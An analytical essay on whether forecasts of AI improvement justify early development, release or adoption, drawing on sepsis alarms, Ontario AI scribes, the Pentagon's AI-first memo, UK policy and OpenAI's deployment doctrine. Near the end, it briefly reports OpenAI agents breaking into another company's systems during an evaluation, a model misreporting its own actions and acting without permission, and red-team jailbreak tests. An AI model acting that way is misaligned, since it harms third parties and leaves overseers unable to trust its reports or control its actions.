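# Whether expected improvement in AI capabilities justifies acting before risks are understood

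## The argument and the terms it turns on

The known limitations of AI systems have often proved temporary. Many people infer that today's faults will probably shrink too, so it makes sense to build, release or adopt a system now, before anyone properly understands its risks. Others accept the same forecast but conclude that safeguards should come first. Here, expected improvement means the forecast that a present limitation of AI systems will shrink or vanish within a stated time. Early action means developing, releasing, adopting or restricting an AI system before people understand its risks.

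A hospital alarm is a small example of this choice. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for patients' records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Outside researchers then tested the model, and their results varied widely. A common measure is the chance that a model scores a patient with sepsis above a patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the outside results between 0.47 and 0.83 on this measure.

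Imagine hospital managers who know all this and who also expect Epic's next version to be much better. They would have been right. Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version beat the old one on every measure at every site. An argument for installing the first version anyway would run like this:

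1. The limitation is temporary.
2. Acting now gains something that waiting loses.
3. The harm done in the meantime is small, or someone can correct it.
4. So act now.

People do reason this way about tools already in clinics. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), reviewed the province's approval of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical appointment and write the notes. All 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with errors when the province tested them on two simulated recordings. Twelve systems wrote down a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented material, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objected that the tests were several years old and that better generations of systems had appeared since, as Canadian Healthcare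 Technology (2026) reported. (The arrangement with the vendors dates from April 2025, so the gap may have been nearer to one year.)

The province even considered expected improvement when it scored vendors. One heading covered, among other things, whether they keep enhancing the accuracy of their notes "as technology evolves". The accuracy of the notes they submitted was worth 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could have made the list with a score of zero for accuracy.

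### How each premise can fail

Any one of the three premises can fail while the other two hold. The first was only partly true for the sepsis model. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. That is a real gain, but most alarms are still false. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence about 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours, and they call heavy alert burden a known limitation of all sepsis prediction models. Hospitals also have to adopt the new version for patients to benefit. In August 2025, about three years after its release, 95 health care organisations were using it for live predictions and more than 100 were still running the original.

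Even if the successor had been flawless, a hospital might have lost very little by leaving the first version switched off until 2022. It would have missed four years of warnings, but this matters little where those warnings were close to chance. The best argument against waiting is probably that early users gain practice. Some evidence supports this, since all four health systems had run the original and replaced it with the new version without changing anything else in their workflow. But the researchers did not set out to measure the effect on deaths, so this evidence doesn't show whether the practice saved any patients.

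The third premise can fail even if the forecast is right and waiting would do serious harm, because improvement limits how long a system keeps making new errors but does not correct those already made. A better AI scribe next year does not help a patient whose record lists the wrong drug today, unless someone notices the mistake and corrects it. If a doctor acts on the record first, the harm may be irreversible.

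Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the gain from acting early outweighs the harm. The first premise is also in tension with the second, because the sooner a much better version arrives, the less a hospital loses by skipping the current one. Economists have studied this tension with formal models of timing.

### Which action, and how little anyone knows

"Act now" covers several decisions, and different people make them. A company develops a system, which for a modern AI model mostly means training it, and then releases it to customers or the public. A hospital, firm or ministry adopts it. A government or regulator may restrict any of these steps. A restriction written before anyone understands a risk is also early action, and it can turn out to be the wrong rule.

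Writers on this subject easily move between developing, releasing and adopting AI as if they were the same action. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The request was about development, but Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, quotes the letter and treats it as a call to pause adoption. A summary of his paper, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, describes a pause in release. An argument about one of these actions may not apply to the others. For example, there can be a good case for letting some hospitals try a tool even if there are sound objections to training a stronger model.

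"Before its risks are understood" is just as loose, because it can describe three situations. In the worst, nobody has identified the risk. Gans gives the example of a new social media algorithm whose short-term effects look harmless but which changes behaviour more broadly once it is in use. In the second, people have identified a risk but not measured it. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario points out that a scribe may misinterpret a speaker with an accent and so get medical details wrong, yet the province asked vendors only to describe their controls against bias, not to provide test results. In the third, people have measured a risk but not tested a safeguard against it. Errors were counted for the 20 scribes, and doctors were supposed to read the notes through as a safeguard, but the auditors found that doctors did not have to sign off that they had. Without a sign-off, it is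 hard to know how often doctors check the notes, let alone how many errors they catch.

A forecast of improvement helps most when someone has measured the error rate, because later tests can then show whether the rate is falling as promised. The accent problem may well be shrinking with each generation of scribes, but a buyer without test results cannot tell. Such a forecast gives no information about a risk that nobody has thought of.

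### Risks from weakness and risks from capability

An AI scribe that writes down the wrong drug does harm because it fails at its task. This is a risk from weakness, and improvement should reduce it, because a system that heard and summarised perfectly would never make that mistake.

The same audit describes a harm of the opposite kind, a risk from capability. In September 2024 an Ontario hospital suffered a privacy breach through a transcription tool that it had not approved and that a former staff member had been using. The tool recorded personal patient information discussed in a meeting, then sent the notes to current and former staff. Nothing in the account suggests that the tool transcribed badly. The breach happened because it could record, transcribe and distribute automatically. A more accurate tool would still have leaked the information, and the leaked notes would have been more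 accurate.

Much of the argument depends on the kind of risk. For risks from weakness, the first premise supports the third, because the total harm stays limited if the fault is going away. For risks from capability, the first premise counts against the third, because the predicted improvement also increases the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a similar result in an economic model. If the damage from a technology is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption. They call this paradoxical, and it does look odd at first, since faster growth also means larger benefits.

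Most real systems carry both kinds of risk, so an upgrade can make a product safer in one respect and more dangerous in another. Saying that the next version will be better therefore settles little unless the speaker specifies which risk it will reduce.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described the general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time they do, control has become expensive and slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his short version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

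Each side of the AI dispute can use half of Collingridge's dilemma. People who favour early release stress the lack of knowledge, since nobody will find a system's harms without using it, while people who favour early restriction stress the loss of control, since the knowledge may come too late to use. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes several ways around it. One is to keep a range of technical options available, so that society does not come to rely on any single technology. Others are to choose technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and to manage how deeply a technology becomes entrenched.

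History also suggests that Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency rather than a law. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Some new technologies cause harm through familiar mechanisms, such as air pollution from combustion, so regulators know roughly what to look for. According to the article, civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, has a remarkably good safety record, partly because technically competent organisations run a small number of plants with several layers of protection.

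Much of this may not carry over to AI. The same article lists, among the risks that have been hardest to manage, those that depend on how people respond to an innovation and those that come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. General-purpose AI models seem to pose both kinds of risk. AI also has thousands of separate buyers, many of them without technical staff, whereas the reactors were at a few dozen sites.

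### Learning, waiting and undoing

Learning by doing means finding out about a technology's harms by using it at growing scale and watching what goes wrong. Learning by waiting means keeping the scale fixed while time and research reveal them. Gans calls learning by waiting "lab learning" and notes that it already works for drugs, medical treatments and building codes, where products behave in use much as they did in tests. He expects it to work less well where AI interacts with human behaviour. For example, generative AI might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A laboratory study could detect the direct effect but miss the later adjustment.

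Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A hospital that holds off in 2018 can still take the 2022 version, a competitor's product or neither, and it will choose with better information. But waiting has this value only if it brings information. The Economic Policy summary uses this point against a pause in AI, arguing that the case for pausing depends on learning about harms during the pause and is usually weak without such learning. Waiting also has option value only if acting now would close off some options. If the hospital could install the system today and remove it tomorrow at no cost, with no lasting harm to anyone, it would keep all its options either way.

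Reversibility is how fully and how easily people can undo a release or an adoption once harm appears. It can change with use. A hospital can in principle switch off an alarm in an afternoon, but Wong and colleagues found that the ideal test, running both sepsis models silently while doctors worked without alerts, was infeasible because the hospitals had come to depend on the models for patient care. The adoption was reversible in the sense that the four health systems replaced the old model, but replacing it could not undo any harm from a missed case of sepsis.

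### Who holds which position

Economists who have modelled the choice disagree mainly about how people learn. Gans argues that the case for faster adoption is generally stronger if harms show up only in real use, and stronger still if adoption is reversible. But in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he grants that the consequences of AI will probably be hard to reverse, and he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the risks over time, and favour gradual adoption. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) take a middle position, in which a regulator chooses between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a sandbox (a controlled setting), then uses the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

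Outside economics, positions divide less neatly. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted laboratories to stop training stronger models while experts worked out shared safety protocols. People who want early safeguards often share the optimists' forecast and fear what it implies, but they face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on little evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. Falk's objection to the Ontario audit relies almost entirely on expected improvement. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario prefers to judge systems by what they can do at the time of purchase, and it asked for live demonstrations, evidence of bias testing and minimum accuracy scores. Supply Ontario, the agency that ran the purchase, agreed to the minimum scores but refused to give accuracy more weight.

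## The case for adopting AI ahead of its capabilities

An organisation that adopts an AI system also gains practice in using it. The system may be out of date within a year, but advocates of early adoption argue that the practice stays useful much longer and cannot be bought when a better model arrives. On this view, even a flawed model can be worth adopting if staff learn enough from working with it.

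A popular maxim sums up the attitude by telling people to assume that today's AI is the worst they will ever use. It is the last of four rules for working with AI in *Co-Intelligence* (2024), by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said much the same on Lenny's Podcast in 2025. The maxim is sound advice about expectations, since someone who tried a chatbot in 2023, found it useless and never went back has a badly outdated idea of what these systems can do.

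The maxim is less reliable as a forecast about a particular product. A developer can withdraw a model that suits a customer, and a new version can be better on average but worse at the task the customer cares about. The maxim also gives no date for the improvement, so a clinic that needs its AI scribe to make fewer errors by March can't plan around it. And it is reassuring only about risks that come from a model's weakness, since more capable models may be more dangerous in the hands of a criminal.

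### Designing for the next model

Product leaders at the AI laboratories apply the maxim to product design. On the podcast 20VC in April 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that start-ups building on its models could either assume the models would stay roughly as they were and fill in what they lacked, or assume they would keep improving at the same pace. He thought nearly everyone should choose the second strategy, and warned that OpenAI would steamroll companies that chose the first. Weil told founders whose products barely worked with current models to keep going, because a model a few months away would probably make them work. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has advised developers to build for the model of six months from now.

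All three had models to sell, but the reasoning holds up regardless of who makes it. Early chatbots could process only a few pages at a time, so some companies wrote elaborate software to feed them long documents in pieces. Much of that work lost its value once models could process a whole book. If a company had spent the same months collecting good documents or learning what its customers wanted to ask, more of its work would have remained useful.

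The advice fits start-ups better than hospitals, though. If a start-up's product doesn't work until the next model arrives, investors lose some money and customers go elsewhere, but a hospital product that doesn't work may harm patients who didn't choose to take the risk. A company can also design for the next model without releasing anything until that model exists, so the advice is an argument for early development. It supports early release or adoption only if people learn something from real use that they couldn't have learned during development.

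### What takes years to build

The serious case for early adoption rests on what has to be in place before a model is useful. A hospital, for example, needs records that software can read, staff who know which outputs to distrust, and time in the working day for someone to check the notes. Insurers, professional bodies and medical schools also have to settle who is responsible for mistakes and what to teach. Economists call these complementary investments because they make a technology much more valuable.

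Suppose a hospital needs three years for this work and an adequate model is two years away. If the hospital starts today, its patients benefit in year three, but if it waits for the model, they benefit in year five. Starting early therefore gains two years of benefits, even though the hospital gets nothing from the current model. The faster models improve, the more likely the hospital is to cause the delay, rather than the model.

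*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how general purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, affect economic statistics. Many industries can use these technologies, but each has to reorganise to do so. For example, a firm with 100 workers might make 100 units a year. In the first year it assigns ten of them to redesign the work, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%. Those ten workers have produced a better way of working, but the statistics leave it out because nobody sold it. The next year all 100 return to production and make 108 units. Measured productivity rises by 20%, which overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the previous year's uncounted investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

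Statisticians miss both the investment firms make, which is an output, and the capital that investment builds up, which is an input. They understate productivity growth when the growth rate of unmeasured investment, multiplied by its share of output, is higher than the growth rate of unmeasured capital, multiplied by its share of income. They overstate it when the first figure is lower. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the investments that went with computer hardware and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level.

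This is a good reason not to give up on a technology after a few disappointing years, but a weaker reason to adopt it early, because failed projects also begin with a dip. The standard example, the history of electricity, also gives little support for adopting early. Paul David, an economic historian, argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors did little for American factories for decades, until owners rebuilt the plants around them in the 1920s. An owner who built a new plant in 1920 presumably didn't need to have electrified an old one in 1895.

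Much of the preparation also doesn't require anyone to rely on a flawed system. A hospital can organize its records, write its own tests and run a model silently alongside its doctors before acting on any output. Some skills, such as knowing when colleagues will stop checking, come only with live use, and part of that experience becomes outdated when the model changes. How much carries over depends on upgrade capture, the share of later progress that an installed system receives without new investment. Encouragingly, four US health systems replaced Epic's sepsis model with another version without changing the rest of their workflow, though both versions had the same maker and did the same job.

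### When there is a rival

Waiting to adopt AI is riskier when a rival could get ahead. A hospital loses little if another hospital learns faster, but a company may lose its customers and an army may lose a war. The rival's head start can also grow if early use brings in data or money that helps it improve further.

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted this version of the argument in a memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). In it the secretary, Pete Hegseth, calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and orders the department to become "AI-first". He writes that models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day", so the armed forces cannot make do with ones that are months or years old. He tells the department's AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and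 makes this a primary criterion for buying them.

The AI office must also measure how fast projects deploy and report on it monthly. A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to give a first demonstration. One of them, GenAI.mil, is a portal that offers commercial AI models to three million soldiers and civilians. Another, Agent Network, is supposed to develop AI agents for decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

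Several of Hegseth's orders are complementary investments of the kind Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe. They don't depend on the models being ready, and they would make sense under almost any forecast. He wants catalogues of the department's data, faster hiring of technical staff, and systems built in modules so that another firm can replace a part without the original contractor. He also asks units to work out how they would have designed their procedures if current AI had existed at the time.

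In the most disputed sentence, Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend, but in a large bureaucracy it can also mean agreement between offices. He also gives no estimate of either risk, and one comparison can hardly hold for every use. A badly drafted travel form wastes a few minutes, whereas nobody can undo a strike on the wrong target. The second kind of use is a realistic prospect, since US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude during Operation Epic Fury through Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

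Hegseth's answer to the worry about interim harm is that the department will correct its mistakes quickly. He wants operators to try systems in the field, send feedback within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". This could work well for errors that users can see. But the 30-day rule makes other errors harder to find, because evidence about one model applies only partly to its successor. A six-week test can't meet the deadline unless the vendor hands over the model before its public release or someone shortens the test.

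### The critics and the replies

Critics have mostly attacked what the memorandum does to testing and oversight. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on procurement law, objects that the waiver board turns governance from a baseline into something officials can negotiate away. It also notes that the department's acquisition staff has been shrinking through retirements, buyouts and redundancies. That leaves fewer people who know why a rule exists and can therefore judge when to waive it.

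Hegseth seems to count testing among the obstacles he wants eliminated, though his wording is somewhat ambiguous. He tells officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes test and evaluation and ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". "Blockers to" could mean obstacles in the testers' way, but the end of the list suggests that he sees testing itself as an obstacle. In a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said "we are blowing up" all of these barriers, according to Lopez's report for the department, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

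Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, complain that the department will judge success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact" to guide future spending, though he names no measure of reliability. Abou-Elias and Hartung also recall the large promises made for earlier military technologies. Before and after the Gulf War of 1991, officials and contractors claimed that a laser-guided weapon needed one bomb per target. Government auditors later found that the air campaign had used, on average, 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed. That history is a reason to doubt sales claims in general, but it is weak evidence about whether language models, which have improved quickly, will continue to improve.

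*The New Iron Triangle*, by the US policy group ARI, offers a more constructive criticism. It argues that the department has sacrificed reliability for speed and capability when it could have had all three. As a warning, it cites the Littoral Combat Ship, for which the US Navy put off early experiments to save time and money. The ships came late and over budget and could not perform their core function, and the Navy began retiring them after less than ten years. As a model, the paper cites Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that put developers and security staff in one team and delivered planning software within months. Both examples suggest that skipping tests can cause delays later. But ARI hand-picked them, and there are surely other cases in which testing simply took longer. ARI wants vendors to certify reliability before the department uses a system in operations.

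Defenders reply by pointing to China. Cameron Stanley, who runs the department's AI office, granted in September that integrating any technology carries risks, but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate among Harvard students that developed the argument more fully. The team defending US policy argued that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk, so an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. Their opponents answered that acceleration does not by itself produce security, and that capabilities could outgrow the institutions meant to govern them.

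Stanley's reply doesn't answer most of his critics. He was responding to people who want to slow the development of advanced AI, whereas ARI wants the department to test systems before adopting them for operations. A country can train the best models in the world and still test them before its soldiers depend on them. The reply is stronger against tests so slow that the other side fields an equivalent system first, but neither Stanley nor his critics say how long the disputed tests would take.

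The administration has since moved partway towards the critics, at least on paper. In June, President Trump signed a directive for all the national security agencies that calls for faster adoption along with testing before deployment, monitoring in use and the ability to shut a system off. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads the directive as requiring both speed and safeguards. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the part about responsibility.

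### What speed has bought so far

The Pentagon's record on speed is mixed. GenAI.mil went from order to launch in 54 days and had 1.7 million active users by August, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). Stanley puts the number of people using AI across the department before then at perhaps 80,000. But in January Hegseth promised that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join the portal that month, and it did not arrive until 31 August, together with ChatGPT (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Claude never joined. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused, a dispute that waiving test requirements would not have settled.

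The number of users is also weak evidence that the work is better. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users found the portal handy for memos, slides and award recommendations, though some doubted that it had much military value. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* notes that the Pentagon has published no error rates or other assessment of the portal's output. That lack of published assessment may be tolerable for drafting, because a reviewer can catch a wrong figure, but it leaves little basis for deciding which harder tasks to give the same models next.

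### Scan, pilot, scale

The British government also wants early adoption, but in stages. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford devised its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which relies less on expected improvement than Hegseth does. Clifford thinks that experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue, but he argues that Britain would gain from today's systems, and from investment in computing and talent, even if progress slowed. He calls this an "asymmetric bet" because he thinks underinvesting is much riskier than overinvesting. This is his judgement rather than a calculation, but a plan that would be useful even if progress slowed is easier to justify than one that depends on rapid progress.

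Under Clifford's method, officials first scan the market to match AI capabilities to departments' problems. They then run quick, cheap pilots with "robust evaluation" and published results. Finally, a central service helps the successful pilots spread. Clifford also proposes contract clauses that oblige suppliers to keep assessing and adopting newer technology, so that a department isn't stuck with the model it first bought. Joshua Gans's preference for small experiments over a general pause, described earlier, supports a similar approach.

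The staged approach keeps more options open than a deadline does, because an organization can stop a failed pilot while it is small. Its weak point is Clifford's recommendation to add bureaucratic controls only as the investment grows, since the price of an AI system is a bad guide to the harm it can do. A transcription tool costs little, but the one in the Ontario hospital sent patients' information to former staff. Controls that grew with the possible harm would work better.

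After a year, ministers counted 38 of the 50 recommendations as met, according to the UK government's follow-up report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded this "a solid C" and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, some 2.4 million scans. A thousand officials in 22 local authorities use Minute, which summarises meetings. Extract turns planning documents into data, and ministers expected to offer it to every council by spring 2026. They also want software that halves the time simple planning applications take, and regional trials of it were due by May.

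Most of these figures, like the Pentagon's, measure how widely a tool is used. In a foreword, a minister does credit AI with halving treatment time for stroke patients, which would be a large benefit, but doesn't say what the comparison was. Judging the X-ray software would require knowing whether radiologists now catch more cancers and how many healthy people they send for unnecessary scans. The number of AI-assisted X-rays doesn't measure either.

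### Whether early adopters gain

According to the British government's plan, AI assistants free up to 20% of an employee's time, and drafting structured reports and forms with AI can cut the time to a finished document by 20% to 80% in professional services. If that is right, current models already save effort on some tasks. But "up to 20%" is the best case, and the wide range for drafting suggests that the saving depends heavily on the task.

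Saving time on a task also does not necessarily benefit the organisation. A firm that drafts its reports in half the time gains little if its reviewers are already overloaded. To benefit, it has to reorganise the reviewing as well, and until it does, the results may look disappointing.

Supporters of early adoption can fairly say that this is how the bottom of a J-curve should look, but failing investments would look the same at this stage. If early practice is as valuable as its advocates claim, a firm that began in 2023 and reorganised should by now be getting more out of the same model than a similar firm that began this year. The British and Pentagon figures don't compare early and late starters, so they can't be used to tell whether the practice has helped.

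## The case for releasing AI early to learn its risks

AI developers have a safety argument for moving early. Some harms appear only when large numbers of people use a system for purposes its makers never considered. If those harms are coming anyway, it is better to discover them with a weak model than with a strong one. OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. It releases successive, stronger models to the public so that both the company and society can learn from each. The process runs roughly as follows:

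1. The developer releases a model with limited abilities, or gives a limited group access to it.
2. It watches what people do with the model and what goes wrong.
3. It repairs the faults it finds by retraining the model, adding filters or changing the rules of use.
4. Schools, courts, employers and regulators adjust to what the model can do.
5. The developer releases a stronger model and starts again.

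OpenAI has described a small example of the repair step. Its models tended to forget instructions during long tasks, so it trained them to remember, and the resulting model stayed within its instructions for longer. OpenAI also built tests from real incidents and reports that improving a model's results on them made it behave more safely in actual use. This is a company's account of its own product, but the case for early release depends on results of this kind.

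The argument is that a flaw does less damage if it is found in a weak model than in a strong one. Suppose a flaw would do $1 million of damage in today's model and $1 billion in a much stronger successor. Even if an early release has only a one in ten chance of exposing the flaw in time for a repair, it saves $100 million on average at a cost of $1 million. A model's weakness is then a reason to release it, because it can do little harm while people learn from it. Unlike a hospital that buys a mediocre AI scribe in the hope that its faults will shrink, a developer following this policy expects the dangers to grow and wants to find them before they do.

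An early release can expose a flaw only if the weak model already has it. The developer must also be able to act on what it learns. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Gans's model of learning by doing also supports early release when harms show up only in real use.

### From GPT-2 to a doctrine

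OpenAI released models gradually before it had a doctrine of doing so. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and published a smaller one because it feared people would use such models to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later described this as "outsized caution" and blamed its earlier belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans, would arrive in a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. His reading seems fairer, since the delay had few downsides and nobody could be sure beforehand that the model would be fairly harmless.

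Sam Altman made the case for early release in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. He wanted humanity to have more than one chance to get AGI right. He argued that releasing weaker systems first would give people and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it while the stakes were relatively low. He thought planning without such experience was very difficult, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He added that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

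He wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the dangers of release, such as helping criminals or speeding up an unsafe race, began to outweigh the benefits. He also wrote that independent review before training might one day be important, and that the public needed standards for when a developer should stop a training run.

But Altman didn't say how anyone would recognise that the balance had shifted. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. A company that earns money from each release has an incentive to decide that the time for caution hasn't come yet.

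### Safeguards before release, and before training

Iterative deployment was still OpenAI's official policy in February 2025, when its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) named it as one of the foundations of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Two months later the company tightened those rules. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model's capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the requirement for Critical models applies even if the company doesn't plan to release them.

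The framework prioritizes harms that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable". Iterative deployment is least suited to these harms, because a developer can't watch for problems and fix them if the damage is immediate or permanent.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that with the right tools Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It then gave access to selected organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for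 a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Even so, in its safety overview for the launch, OpenAI (2026) called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

Restricting the riskiest functions limits who can misuse them, but a gap of days between the first users and the general public leaves little time to learn from the first group. OpenAI relied heavily on tests it ran before release. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also set up decoy targets because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the simulated tests, and Astra never did. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so holding back a public release would not have prevented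 it.

On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it isn't claiming that it can already produce them. The guidelines don't cover internal use or public release, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

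OpenAI also cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in TheZvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

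By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model. The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In September,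 Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had called for developers to pace their progress.

OpenAI has given up the doctrine's central idea for the most dangerous capabilities, but still follows it for more ordinary faults. In 2023, it treated release as one of the main ways to find out whether a model was safe. It now says that the evidence on dangerous capabilities must come before release, and that Critical models must have safeguards in place during development. Altman's essay allowed for a change like this. OpenAI still releases strong models to the public and learns about their more ordinary faults from what happens.

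In *AI policy window*, OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. It is less clear how firmly this commitment binds the company, because the Preparedness Framework lets its leaders reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

### The compute overhang

Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) also contains an argument against delay. AGI could arrive soon or late, and could then improve slowly or quickly. According to the copy posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival followed by slow improvement. One reason was that an early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang", a reserve of computing power that developers could use for AI but haven't yet used. A larger reserve allows a larger jump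 in capabilities when developers start using it.

The same reasoning is also an argument against a pause. Suppose the computing power available to a leading developer triples every year. Without a pause, the developer trains a model with three times today's computing power after one year and another with nine times after two, and it can study the first while preparing the second. If a government forbids new training runs for two years while factories keep making chips, the first model after the ban can use nine times today's computing power, and nobody will have studied one that used three times. If researchers also find better training methods during the ban, the jump in capability will be even larger.

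But the developer in this example has nine times the computing power after two years with or without the pause. With the pause, the developer skips the intermediate model, and researchers get two years to study the models they already have. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much they can learn without a stronger model. A long ban might also shrink the reserve of computing power, since investors have less reason to pay for data centres if nobody may train models on them, though demand for running existing models would sustain some investment.

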